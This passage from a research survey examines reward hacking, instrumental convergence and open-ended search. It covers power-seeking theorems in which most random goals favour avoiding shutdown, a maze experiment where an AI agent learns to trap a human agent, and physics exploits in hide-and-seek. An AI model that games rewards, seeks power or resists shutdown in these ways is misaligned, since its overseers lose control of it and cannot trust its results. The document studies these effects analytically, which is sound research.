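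Every case of model exploitation can also be described as reward hacking in one fixed environment, with a suitable second reward function. This fits the StarCraft handover, which the designers could have fixed by changing either the rules or the reward. But some reward hacking can't be described as model exploitation. If the reward depends only on which button the agent presses, and every policy ignores the current state when choosing buttons, then rewarding the wrong button can change how the policies rank, but a mistake about what happens next can't.

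The paper also measures how bad a reversal can be. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest gap between the two models' predictions for any state and action, measured as the biggest difference in the probability they give to any set of next states. Ignore a reversal unless both models see a difference of more than ε between the two policies. Then no reversal of that size exists as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

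*H* = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For example, with a tolerance of ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps when the error δ is 0.01 and 101 steps when δ is 0.0001, so looking roughly ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

An environment with only two states and two actions attains this bound exactly. There, one action keeps the agent in the rewarding state, the other risks a permanent fall into the unrewarding one, and the two models disagree about which action is which. Adding states can't make the worst case worse for the same error and horizon. A larger world might make errors more common or give the agent more ways to find them, but the formula doesn't cover either effect.

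### Why agents with different goals might want the same thing

Another set of theorems concerns what agents with different goals would have in common, without modeling a designer. According to the idea of instrumental convergence, most capable agents would try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because doing so helps with a wide range of goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this idea into theorems about the structure of environments.

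Suppose an agent can go left to an end state X, or right to a junction where it chooses between end states Y and Z. It stays in its end state for ever and cares only about the reward there. If the rewards of X, Y and Z are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies to the right with probability 2/3. If X means that the agent has been switched off, most goals drawn this way favour avoiding shutdown, although survival is not part of any of them.

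Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there. They write it in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the best return available from state *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and E is an average over the possible reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, which keeps POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, X has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. This equals the probability of going right only by coincidence, since a different distribution of rewards would generally change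 the POWER without changing the probability.

The general theorems compare different ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states, and they don't require the rewards to be independent. Suppose X is on the left, and Y and Z are on the right. An agent that values X, Y and Z at 3, 2 and 1 goes left, but four of the six ways to arrange those values put the 3 on the right. Thorstad (2026) states the general result plainly in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Suppose two actions each lead to a region that the agent can't enter any other way, and the first region's possible futures include a relabelled copy of the second's. Then, whatever the initial distribution of rewards, at least as many shufflings make the first action more likely to be optimal as make the second more likely.

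Unlike the hackability theorems, this result depends on the shape of the environment. If the left branch also led to two end states, the probability in the example would drop to a half. But an environment with the required shape needs only three end states and two choices. The theorem also concerns optimal policies, which a trained agent may never find.

POWER alone doesn't determine what an optimal agent will do. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first action is optimal with a probability of 1/3, and the second with a probability of 2/3. More options are useful in general, but reaching them can take an agent away from the states that most goals favour. The theorem's conclusion depends on the conditions on the regions, and a researcher who measured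 only POWER would make the wrong prediction here.

### What counts as a separate state

The result also depends on how finely the environment is divided into states. Suppose the agent in the small example has two buttons at every step, and the state includes a log of every button it has pressed. An agent that goes left still reaches X whichever button it presses next, but the two presses now lead to different states because their logs differ. There are therefore four possible results after two steps, two on each side. If each has its own independent reward, the best lies to the right with probability 2/4, so the tendency to keep options open disappears.

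If an environment has the same number of actions at every step, unrolling it in this way turns its state graph into a uniform tree, in which every branch has the same number of futures. The agent can still do the same things in the world, which suggests that the original result came from a choice of notation.

The natural reply is that the goals explain the change in probability. In the tree, the reward under a typical random goal depends on which useless buttons the agent pressed after somebody switched it off. If the reward depends only on X, Y and Z, both histories through X receive the same reward, and the probability returns to 2/3. People usually want agents to affect the world, and seldom have preferences about a log. This reply is fairly convincing, but it makes the theorem somewhat less general, because it requires an assumption about which differences affect the reward.

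A log that keeps recording an agent's choices after its destruction is artificial, but a very detailed description of a physical world may contain traces of everything the agent has done. If two actions never lead to the same state, the world's states already form a tree without an added log. Extra physical detail can then make an environment richer in the ordinary sense while removing the effect, at least for goals drawn independently over its states.

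Thorstad raises a similar problem. He replaces the state in which the agent is switched off with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every other region, and the theorem implies that most shufflings favour entering it. Thorstad argues that a defender of the theorem must then accept either that telling agents about Dreamland would easily fix the danger, or that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same. In the second case, the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour.

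The second conclusion is more plausible, and it doesn't refute the theorem. If an agent is indifferent between all ways of counting sheep, Dreamland should be one state, just as the two logged histories through X should. But anyone using the theorem must then know enough about the agent's goals to decide which states to merge, and the theorem was attractive largely because it seemed to require little of that knowledge.

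### How much random goals can predict

More fundamentally, Thorstad doubts that shuffling possible goals helps predict what a particular agent will do. He assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping these values would favour robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would produce many more shufflings that favour a crime. This doesn't make him likely to commit one, because his genes and upbringing didn't choose his values by shuffling. Training doesn't choose an agent's goals that way either. He also points out that keeping one's options open falls far short of disempowering humanity, since an agent could seek this kind of power to save the whales.

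Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, had partly answered an earlier version of this argument. He uses random goals to represent ignorance about what an agent wants, and doesn't claim that real agents acquire goals at random. He argues that anyone with good evidence about an agent's goals should use it, but that without such evidence, even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be reason enough to worry. This defends using the theorems as a reason for caution when little is known. It doesn't give a rate at which trained agents will seek power, and Tarsney doesn't claim one.

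Tarsney also shows that power is convergent in a more general setting than Turner and colleagues used. His agents move through a finite tree of choices and chance events, and can have any utilities over the final outcomes. One position gives an agent more power than another if the agent can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could from the other position, and some others too. An agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose the position with more power, and may accept some risk or sacrifice to reach it.

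But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what a random agent will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the other nine gets a utility of 1 from the first position and 11/12 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second. Predicting which position most agents will choose therefore requires knowing which kind of agent is more common.

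The problem shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because that position is at least as good as any other for every agent in Tarsney's framework. He therefore thinks convergence is more informative about an agent with a real chance of controlling nearly everything than about one among many powerful rivals. Most experimental environments fall between these cases, where the theorems can support a prediction only if one option clearly includes another.

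### A maze with two agents

One agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings, but who would all agree if any of them suggested something else. Each of them could get any pizza, so each has absolute power over the order. Harris and Suo (2022) ran experiments at the company Gladstone AI to study when one agent's power does reduce another's.

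They put two agents in a maze of 31 cells, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. Either agent could be in any cell, so there were 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. They drew many pairs of reward functions, independently for the two agents. The human agent learned a policy for each of its reward functions, and the researchers then froze those policies. The AI agent learned the best policy against each frozen one, which gave it a large advantage because the human agent could never adapt.

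Harris and Suo calculated each agent's POWER in every joint state. They call the agents instrumentally misaligned if their POWER values are negatively correlated, so that states that are good for one tend to be bad for the other. The values were negatively correlated even when the agents could pass through each other. The human agent had the most POWER when it stood at a junction and the AI agent was in a dead end.

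Part of this result comes from how the rewards were assigned. Each of the 961 joint states had its own random reward, so every move by the AI agent changed the rewards available to the human agent. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own cell, two agents that couldn't touch would not have affected each other. The result therefore shows competition between agents whose goals are unrelated but whose rewards depend on each other's positions.

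The researchers then added one rule, that the agents could not occupy the same cell, which left 31 × 30 = 930 joint states. The rule reduced the misalignment among short-sighted agents, because standing next to each other now limited both agents' movements. Both had less POWER there, so both had reason to keep apart.

The same rule made the misalignment worse among far-sighted agents. The maze had a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and the AI agent could now trap the human agent inside by standing in the way. In the states where the AI agent was close enough to do this, its POWER was highest and the human agent's POWER was low. Nobody had rewarded the AI agent for trapping the human agent, but the option was useful for many of its randomly drawn goals because it gave the AI agent control over where the human agent could go.

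In a world of fewer than a thousand states, adding one rule had opposite effects depending on how far ahead the agents looked. No one could have predicted either effect from the number of states or rules. The rule removed 31 states but created a new strategy.

Harris and Suo were also surprised that signs of corridor-blocking emerged fairly abruptly as they increased the discount factor above a certain value. They call this observation anecdotal and did not publish the data behind it, and they present their results as examples chosen from hundreds of experiments. Turner and colleagues proved that POWER for a single agent changes continuously with the discount factor, which rules out a jump in that simpler case. With two agents, the frozen human policies can also change as the discount factor rises, so the proof doesn't settle how sudden the change in the maze could be.

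## Intermediate steps that make a complex strategy reachable

Even when a theorem guarantees that an environment contains a high-scoring misaligned strategy, a search still has to reach it. Learning and evolution both work by comparing the policies they have tried. If every policy near the starting point scores the same, those comparisons don't indicate which direction to search, no matter how high a distant strategy would score.

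Suppose a strategy consists of ten instructions in a fixed order, with 26 possibilities for each. If only the complete sequence earns a reward, a random guess has one chance in 26¹⁰, or about 140 trillion. If each correct instruction earns a reward and the search keeps it, about 26 guesses are needed per instruction, or 260 in all. The strategy and its final reward are the same in both cases, but the second search has stepping stones, which are intermediate forms that it keeps or rewards and can build on to reach more complex ones.

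### Rewards for simpler functions in Avida

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) measured how much intermediate steps matter. They used Avida, a software world in which small programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for the energy to run their instructions. These "digital organisms" get some energy in proportion to their length, and more if they perform logic functions on 32-bit strings that they read from the environment.

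The hardest rewarded function was EQU, which compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The organisms have only one logic instruction, nand, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. They must build every other function from it. EQU takes at least five nands, combined with instructions that move data around, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. The rewards rose with difficulty:

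| Function | Fewest nands needed | Energy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR with one input inverted | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND with one input inverted | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program. Fifteen of the instructions copied the program, and the other 35 did nothing. The program performed no logic functions, and no single mutation could give it one. The populations then evolved for the equivalent of about 16,000 generations of this ancestor.

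| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more programs, averaging 21.5 million different ones compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded. They tested more because their programs tended to be shorter and to reproduce faster. Both figures are tiny fractions of the roughly 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions. EQU might still evolve this way, but with no successes in 50 runs, a success rate above about 6 per cent is unlikely.

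No particular step was essential. The middle row covers 36 environments, one for each way of leaving out one or two of the eight simpler functions, and EQU evolved at least once in all of them. The drop from 46 to 34 per cent could be chance (*p* = 0.08). The organisms that gave rise to EQU could already perform four to eight of the simpler functions, but no single function was present in all of these organisms.

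The software recorded every ancestor, so the researchers could trace how EQU arose. In one population it appeared after 111 steps, of which 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The last step before EQU destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers undid that mutation, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the function depended on a harmful mutation immediately before it. A step that makes a complex strategy reachable may therefore reduce fitness when it first appears.

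Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by studying a function that organisms could build from simpler useful ones. They reply that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the researchers chose functions that share parts and rewarded the harder ones more. We therefore can't infer from their result how often an environment contains rewarded intermediate steps that nobody put there.

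### Scores that point the wrong way

Intermediate rewards can also lead a search into a dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such problems deceptive. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The usual score is how close the robot finishes to the goal. But in the harder of their two mazes, some dead ends were close to the goal, and the search had to go through robots that finished much farther away before it could find one that succeeded.

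Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal. The experimenter chooses a description of behaviour, which in the maze was the place where the robot finished. An archive keeps behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. A new robot *x* then scores

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) · Σ dist(*x*, μ*ᵢ*),

where μ₁ to μ*ₖ* are the *k* most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population. The score is the average distance to them. Robots with high scores reproduce, and any robot whose score exceeds a threshold enters the archive. When many robots have finished in the same dead end, finishing there earns very little and the search moves on. Whidden's stored Pokemon screens worked in a similar way, with the screen in place of the finishing point.

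In 39 of 40 runs on the hard maze, novelty search found a robot that reached the goal. Selection for closeness to the goal succeeded in 3 runs and random selection in 4. All three methods used the same maze, robot and breeding algorithm, so the difference came from which intermediate behaviours the search kept.

How Lehman and Stanley described the robots' behaviour also affected the results. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, because robots in quite different parts of the maze counted as the same. Yet it still solved the maze consistently when they divided the floor into four squares and recorded only the square where each robot finished. A crude description can work if it distinguishes useful intermediate steps from dead ends.

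### An algorithm that builds its own steps

Novelty search leaves the environment fixed. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) present an algorithm that creates new environments while it trains agents to solve them. They tested it on a simulated two-legged walker that crosses obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting and effort, and loses 100 if it falls, which ends the trial. A course counts as solved if the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points.

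POET starts with one flat course and an untrained agent, and then repeats four operations:

1. It generates new courses by randomly altering existing ones, for example by widening a gap. Only courses on which the paired agent already scores at least 200 can serve as parents.
2. It filters the new courses by difficulty. The parent's agent tries each one, and POET discards those on which it scores below 50 or above 300. It gives priority to courses unlike earlier ones, according to the general description, although the experimental settings put the lowest-scoring courses first. When the list of active courses is full, the oldest ones drop out.
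3. It trains each agent on its own course, here with evolution strategies.
4. At intervals it tries every agent on all the other courses. If a visiting agent does better than the resident one, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

POET's difficulty filter is looser than that of an earlier algorithm, minimal criterion coevolution, which accepted a maze only if some existing agent could already solve it. POET also keeps courses that are slightly too hard for every current agent, since agents may learn to solve them with training.

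The transfers sometimes helped in unexpected directions, such as from a harder course back to an easier one. In one run, the agent on the flat course learned to shuffle along on its knees. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it stumbled until it learned to stand up and jump. When POET copied the standing agent back to the flat course and trained it further, it reached a score of 349. The kneeling agent, trained for the same time without transfers, never learned to stand and reached only 309.

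Wang and colleagues also trained new agents from scratch on courses that POET had created and solved, each with only one kind of obstacle. The best scores from five training runs on each course were 17.9 with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 with high stumps, far below the required 230. The agents walked to the first serious obstacle and froze, which kept the points they had earned. A failed jump would have lost them 100 points.

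A gradual curriculum also fell short on courses that could combine gaps, stumps and rough ground. It started with flat ground and made the obstacles more like those of a target course each time the agent scored 200. With the same amount of training as POET, it often solved the easiest class of target courses but couldn't match POET on the two harder classes. So a series of steps leading straight towards the target isn't always enough, and the useful skill may come from a course that nobody would have put in the series.

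This comparison favours POET, because the researchers chose the targets from courses that POET had already solved. Researchers can't aim POET at a target, and it might do badly on a hard course chosen by someone else. A fairer test removed only the transfers. In three runs without transfers, POET solved none of the hardest class of courses, while all three normal runs solved some. According to the follow-up paper *Enhanced POET* (2020), the original algorithm still had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

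### What endless novelty might require

Researchers in artificial life have tried to list what a system needs to keep producing novelty. In *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros and Stanley (2014) propose four conditions. They built a world, Chromaria, where they could remove one condition at a time. Its creatures are coloured shapes that start in the centre and look for a place to "plant" themselves. A creature succeeds if its colours roughly match those in front of it, and it can reproduce only after planting itself. There is no explicit competition, and every creature that plants itself eventually gets a turn to reproduce.

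| Proposed condition | How Chromaria meets it | Result of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals must achieve something non-trivial before they reproduce (the minimal criterion) | A creature must find matching colours | Stagnation, in a 2016 experiment |
| New individuals create new ways to meet the criterion | The bodies of planted creatures offer new colours to match | Much less variety, in the 2014 experiment |
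| Individuals decide where and how they interact with the world | Each creature steers by its own sensors | Not tested in either experiment |
| Individuals have no fixed limit on size and complexity | The genetic encoding can keep growing | Not tested in either experiment |

To remove the second condition, Soros and Stanley made the creatures invisible to one another. They ran ten populations this way and ten normally, divided between two worlds with different coloured borders. After 50,000 reproductions, the normal populations had spread out and developed new colours, while the invisible ones had not. In one world, a measure of how widely the creatures' paths varied was 1,273 for the normal populations and 380 for the invisible ones. In the other world, it was 1,579 and 625.

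Part of this difference is a direct result of the change, because creatures that can't see one another can match only the border and the white background, which leaves fewer places open to them. The experiment still shows that evolution used the extra opportunities when they existed, but it can't show that novelty would have continued forever.

Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, tested the first condition in 50 longer runs. They varied how closely the colours had to match, and in ten runs they set no criterion, so every creature could reproduce. Evolution stagnated when the criterion was very strict or absent. At intermediate strictness, the population diversified in an orderly way. POET's filter applies the same idea by rejecting courses that are too hard or too easy.

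These papers support the other two conditions by argument. If creatures couldn't choose where to act, the designer would have to choose for them, and would need to foresee opportunities that don't exist yet. If their complexity had a fixed limit, the supply of new forms would eventually run out. Soros (2018), in *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, describes Chromaria experiments designed to test the conditions, but observes that the field lacks an empirically validated theory.

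Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, proposes five requirements, which he considers both necessary and sufficient:

- individuals robust enough to survive until they reproduce;
- a medium that allows a practically unlimited variety of individuals and interactions;
- parents that can produce offspring more complex than themselves;
- mutations that often lead from one viable individual to another;
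- a continuing drive to change, for example from neighbours that are also evolving.

Taylor supports all five requirements for endless novelty with examples from biology and artificial life, but does not test any of them by removing it in an experiment. The Avida runs come close to testing the fourth, the need for stepping stones, because they removed the rewards for the intermediate steps towards EQU. But they only looked for EQU, and evolving one complex function is a much more modest result than endless novelty.

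Other proposals list different conditions for open-endedness. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) adds fission, fusion and cooperation to the standard conditions of variation, heredity and selection. Taylor argues in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) that the usual evolutionary conditions explain only how a system explores possibilities already present in it, while more radical novelty depends on the system's building blocks and physical laws. The lists differ partly because they concern different kinds of open-endedness.

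### Starting from rare rewards

In *Autoverse*, Earle and Togelius (2024) suggest two reasons why open-ended learning has tended to stop at a low level of ability. The environments may not be rich enough. An untrained agent in a newly generated environment may also never see a reward, because reaching it takes an unusual sequence of actions that nothing has prepared the agent to try. Earle and Togelius suspect that reinforcement learning works in familiar games partly because designers have, knowingly or not, built useful assumptions into their agents.

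Autoverse is a language for simple grid games whose rules replace one pattern of tiles with another. An evolutionary algorithm changes the rules, the rewards and the starting layout. It favours games in which a tree search, a program that tries out possible sequences of moves, must examine many states before it finds its best solution. A neural network then learns to imitate those solutions. The plan is to train the network further with reinforcement learning, which it would begin with some ability to earn rewards.

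The abstract reports that this approach improves the resulting agents, but the published experiments don't test that. They compare only agents trained by imitation, and show that agents do better when they can see the whole board and the rules of the game. The conclusion leaves jump-starting reinforcement learning to future work. So it remains a plausible hypothesis here that agents struggle to start learning from rare rewards, and the proposed solution is untested. If the hypothesis is right, an agent that already has useful habits needs fewer intermediate steps in its environment.

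The measure of difficulty also had a loophole. Most of the evolved games were chaotic, with much of the board changing at every step. Earle and Togelius point out that a search rarely reaches the same state twice in such a game, so it examines more states even if the player's actions make no difference. They think this can't fully explain why the games were chaotic, because chaotic games remained common late in evolution, when they must also have responded strongly to the player.

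### Steps towards an exploit

Intermediate steps help a search reach a complex strategy whether or not the designer wants that strategy. Layzell's reward for a strong signal gave the search a first step towards both an oscillator and a circuit that amplified radio waves. The frozen walkers stopped at an intermediate step. They earned points for every bit of progress along the course, so walking up to the first gap and standing there earned more than falling in. If they had earned points only for finishing, stopping at the gap would have earned no more than staying at the start.

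Partial credit does less harm if it can't be collected repeatedly. In Avida, an organism could earn each reward only once in its life, so it gained nothing by repeating an easy function, whereas an agent in CoastRunners could keep scoring by hitting the same targets again.

Removing one step may not close the route to an exploit. When Lenski and colleagues stopped rewarding one or two simpler functions, about a third of the populations still evolved EQU by other paths. Similarly, a designer who traces an exploit to one intermediate reward and deletes it could find that the system still reaches the exploit another way. EQU stopped evolving only when all eight simpler functions went unrewarded, and in most environments, removing every intermediate reward would also make the intended solution much harder to find.

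A large world without graded steps may therefore produce fewer surprises than a small one that has them. Lehman and Stanley found some evidence for this when they removed two outer walls of their hard maze, which let robots wander into unlimited empty space. Novelty search had solved the closed maze in 39 of 40 runs, but it solved the open one in only 5 of 100. Selection for closeness to the goal solved the open maze in 2 of 100. A robot could now do something new by leaving in a slightly different direction, which didn't help the search find ways around walls. Soros and colleagues recount that a later version of novelty search dealt with this by letting only robots that stayed inside the maze reproduce.

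The added space was empty, and space with obstacles might have offered more useful steps. The experiment also counted arrivals at an intended goal, so applying the result to exploits is an inference. The inference is reasonable because novelty search had no information about where the goal was, so an exploit at the same spot would have been just as hard to reach.

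## Other agents as part of the environment

Removing the maze's outer walls gave the robots more places to go but no new problems to solve. Adding another agent that learns does create new problems, because when one side finds a better strategy, the other faces a harder problem, even though the map and the rules haven't changed. When populations adapt to each other in this way, it is called co-evolution. Reinforcement learning gets a similar effect from self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself.

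### Parasites in a shared memory

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, gave the programs in Tierra a shared memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The founding program was 80 instructions long. It found its own beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a block of memory and copied itself there one instruction at a time. Each program had its own simulated processor, and the processors took turns running for a short time. Once the memory was about 80 per cent full, the system deleted programs, mostly those that were old or had made many errors. Mutations were random changes to single bits.

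Two of Tierra's rules mattered a great deal. Only the program that owned a block of memory could write to it, but any other program could read and run the instructions there. Programs also jumped to a pattern rather than a numbered address. The processor searched outwards from the jump instruction and went to the nearest match, even if it was in another program's block.

A single changed bit could therefore start a line of parasites by making the marker for the copying routine match the marker for the end of the program. A program with this mutation measured its length as 45 instructions, so its offspring lacked the copying routine and couldn't reproduce alone. But when an offspring's processor searched for the missing routine, it found the one in a nearby full-length program and ran that. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

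The 45-instruction program could reproduce because it could execute another program's code. If the memory protection had prevented programs from running each other's instructions as well as writing over them, the 45-instruction program would have left no descendants. Ray did not test this, but he traced the mechanism instruction by instruction, which leaves little doubt.

The parasites then became a problem for the other programs. Some programs with 79 instructions resisted them, but a parasite with 51 instructions got round the resistance. Hyperparasites had a copying routine that never handed control back. When a parasite ran it, the routine loaded the hyperparasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on made copies of the hyperparasite. This drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. Some programs that evolved in this population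 could reproduce only beside similar programs, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control back to it. Eventually, cheaters with 27 instructions settled between these neighbours and captured control as it passed.

Tierra's physical setting was very simple, with uniform memory and evenly shared processor time. Ray expected it to favour programs that copied themselves with less computation, and it did. But in much of the evolution, programs found ways to exploit one another. In one test, Ray started a community with programs of 20 sizes, and only the eight smallest sizes survived. When he added a parasite to the same starting community, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite. This was a single comparison, so the result is only suggestive.

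### A controlled test with parasites

*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) reports a larger experiment in Avida. In earlier work there, the difficult function EQU had evolved only when simpler functions also earned rewards that rose with difficulty. In this experiment, hosts could survive by performing any of nine functions, but harder functions earned no more than easy ones. A parasite could infect a host only if they shared a function, and it then took 80 per cent of the host's processor time.

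EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them. A host that switched to a new function escaped the parasites that attacked the old one. Most hosts performed one function, but individual parasites often performed four or five, so they could still attack hosts that returned to an earlier function. This kept the hosts from cycling endlessly between two easy functions. They could escape only by finding functions they hadn't used before, which were usually harder.

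Zaman and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping only one successful mutant at each step, which removed the parasites' collective memory of earlier hosts. The hosts then became no more complex than hosts without parasites. In other runs, they froze the parasite population halfway through its evolution, or replayed its recorded changes without letting it respond to the new hosts. In both cases, the hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts in live co-evolution. Varied or changing opponents therefore increased the hosts' complexity, and opponents that could respond increased it further.

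Co-evolution does not guarantee such a memory. *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks* (Guttenberg, Virgo and Penn, 2018) observes that artificial evolving systems often settle early on a few kinds of organism. A system that has only one dominant form at a time loses its record of the others, and nothing then favours new forms over old ones. Even where theory predicts a stable mixture of types, a finite population may fail to sustain it.

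### Hide-and-seek

In the best-known example from reinforcement learning, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained small neural networks to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*). Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

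The hiders each received 1 point per time step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. For the first 40 per cent of a game the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents lost 10 points for going too far outside the play area. No reward depended directly on boxes or ramps.

| Strategy | Approximate number of games played before it appeared |
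|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early in training |
| Hiders lock boxes together or against walls to make a shelter | 25 million |
| Seekers push a ramp against the shelter and jump in | 100 million |
| Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | 110 million |
| Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

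Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps. Agents could ride boxes, which the researchers called box surfing, because an agent could apply a force to itself even when it was not touching the ground. An agent that stood on a box and held on to it moved the box too. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted the chasing and the forts but not the surfing. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies.

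Other exploits also used the edges and physics of the playground. Early versions had no boundary, and Dharna and colleagues recount that hiders grabbed a wall and ran backwards behind it forever, so they always won. This is probably overstated, since OpenAI's video captions, as Packt reproduces them, describe the behaviour as rare and mention a box rather than a wall. The researchers stopped it with walls and the penalty for leaving. Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

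These strategies won games, but Baker and colleagues classed them as unwanted because they had hoped for tool use that people would recognise. Competition rewarded any strategy that helped a team win, whether it involved building a shelter or exploiting a flaw in the physics.

### Rooms, scale and changed rules

Baker and colleagues then made the games less varied. With randomly placed walls, all six stages appeared even when each side had one agent and there were always seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, only four stages appeared when each team had one to three agents, and only two appeared when one hider faced one seeker. In those one-on-one games, hiders ran away and sometimes carried a box as a shield.

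The researchers present this as evidence that varied training helps, but the comparison removed the walls instead of keeping them in fixed positions. Walls also make shelters easier to build, since a hider can close off a corner with fewer boxes than it would need in the open. In a separate, simpler version with fixed interior walls, movable doorways, two boxes and one ramp, agents still reached the fourth stage, defence against ramps. The presence of walls may therefore have mattered as much as their variety.

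The amount of training data per update also mattered. The standard setup used batches of 64,000 short stretches of play, and in the scale tests its agents took 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach ramp defence. Halving the batch size barely changed the number of games needed. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents did not reach ramp defence in the games allowed. The rules, objects and opponents were the same, so a researcher who had tried only the small batches would have underestimated what the environment made possible.

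One of the most informative results came from a variant in which seekers scored by eating food and hiders scored by keeping them from it. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase, when the seekers couldn't move, to push them into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues call this completely surprising. The strategy resembles the one in the two-agent maze, where trapping the other agent was useful for many different goals, but here the agents discovered it through learning.

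In another variant, hiders could earn extra points from food that kept reappearing at random within a central square, as long as they stayed hidden. When the square's sides were a sixth as long as the play area's, the hiders learned to enclose the whole square after about 15 billion time steps. When they were a fifth as long, this took about 45 billion. When they were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves. Opponents can keep creating problems for an agent to solve, but if a problem is slightly too large, the agent may learn a simpler strategy instead of a more complex one.

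### Can behaviour be more complex than its environment?

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, argue that self-play can produce behaviour far more complex than the environment. An agent that trains against its equals always has opponents of about the right difficulty, and they improve as it does. They tested this on simulated four-legged and humanoid bodies in four contests: a race past an opponent, a blocking game, sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. The winner received 1,000 points and the loser usually lost 1,000.

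The agents learned to duck under a raised arm, feint before kicking, and step aside at the edge of the ring when an opponent charged, though nobody rewarded these moves directly. But the human-shaped body had 17 powered joints, and a physics engine calculated its balance and collisions, so the environment was not simple even though the arenas were.

The agents also needed help at the start of training. An untrained body falls over long before it can win, so for the first 10 to 15 per cent of training the researchers gave rewards for basic skills such as standing and moving forward, then reduced these rewards to zero. In a comparison group, sumo wrestlers that kept the extra rewards throughout mostly stood up and moved to the centre of the ring, and they usually lost to wrestlers that had switched to the reward for winning. So the early rewards made it possible for the agents to learn to walk,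 and competition produced much of their later behaviour.

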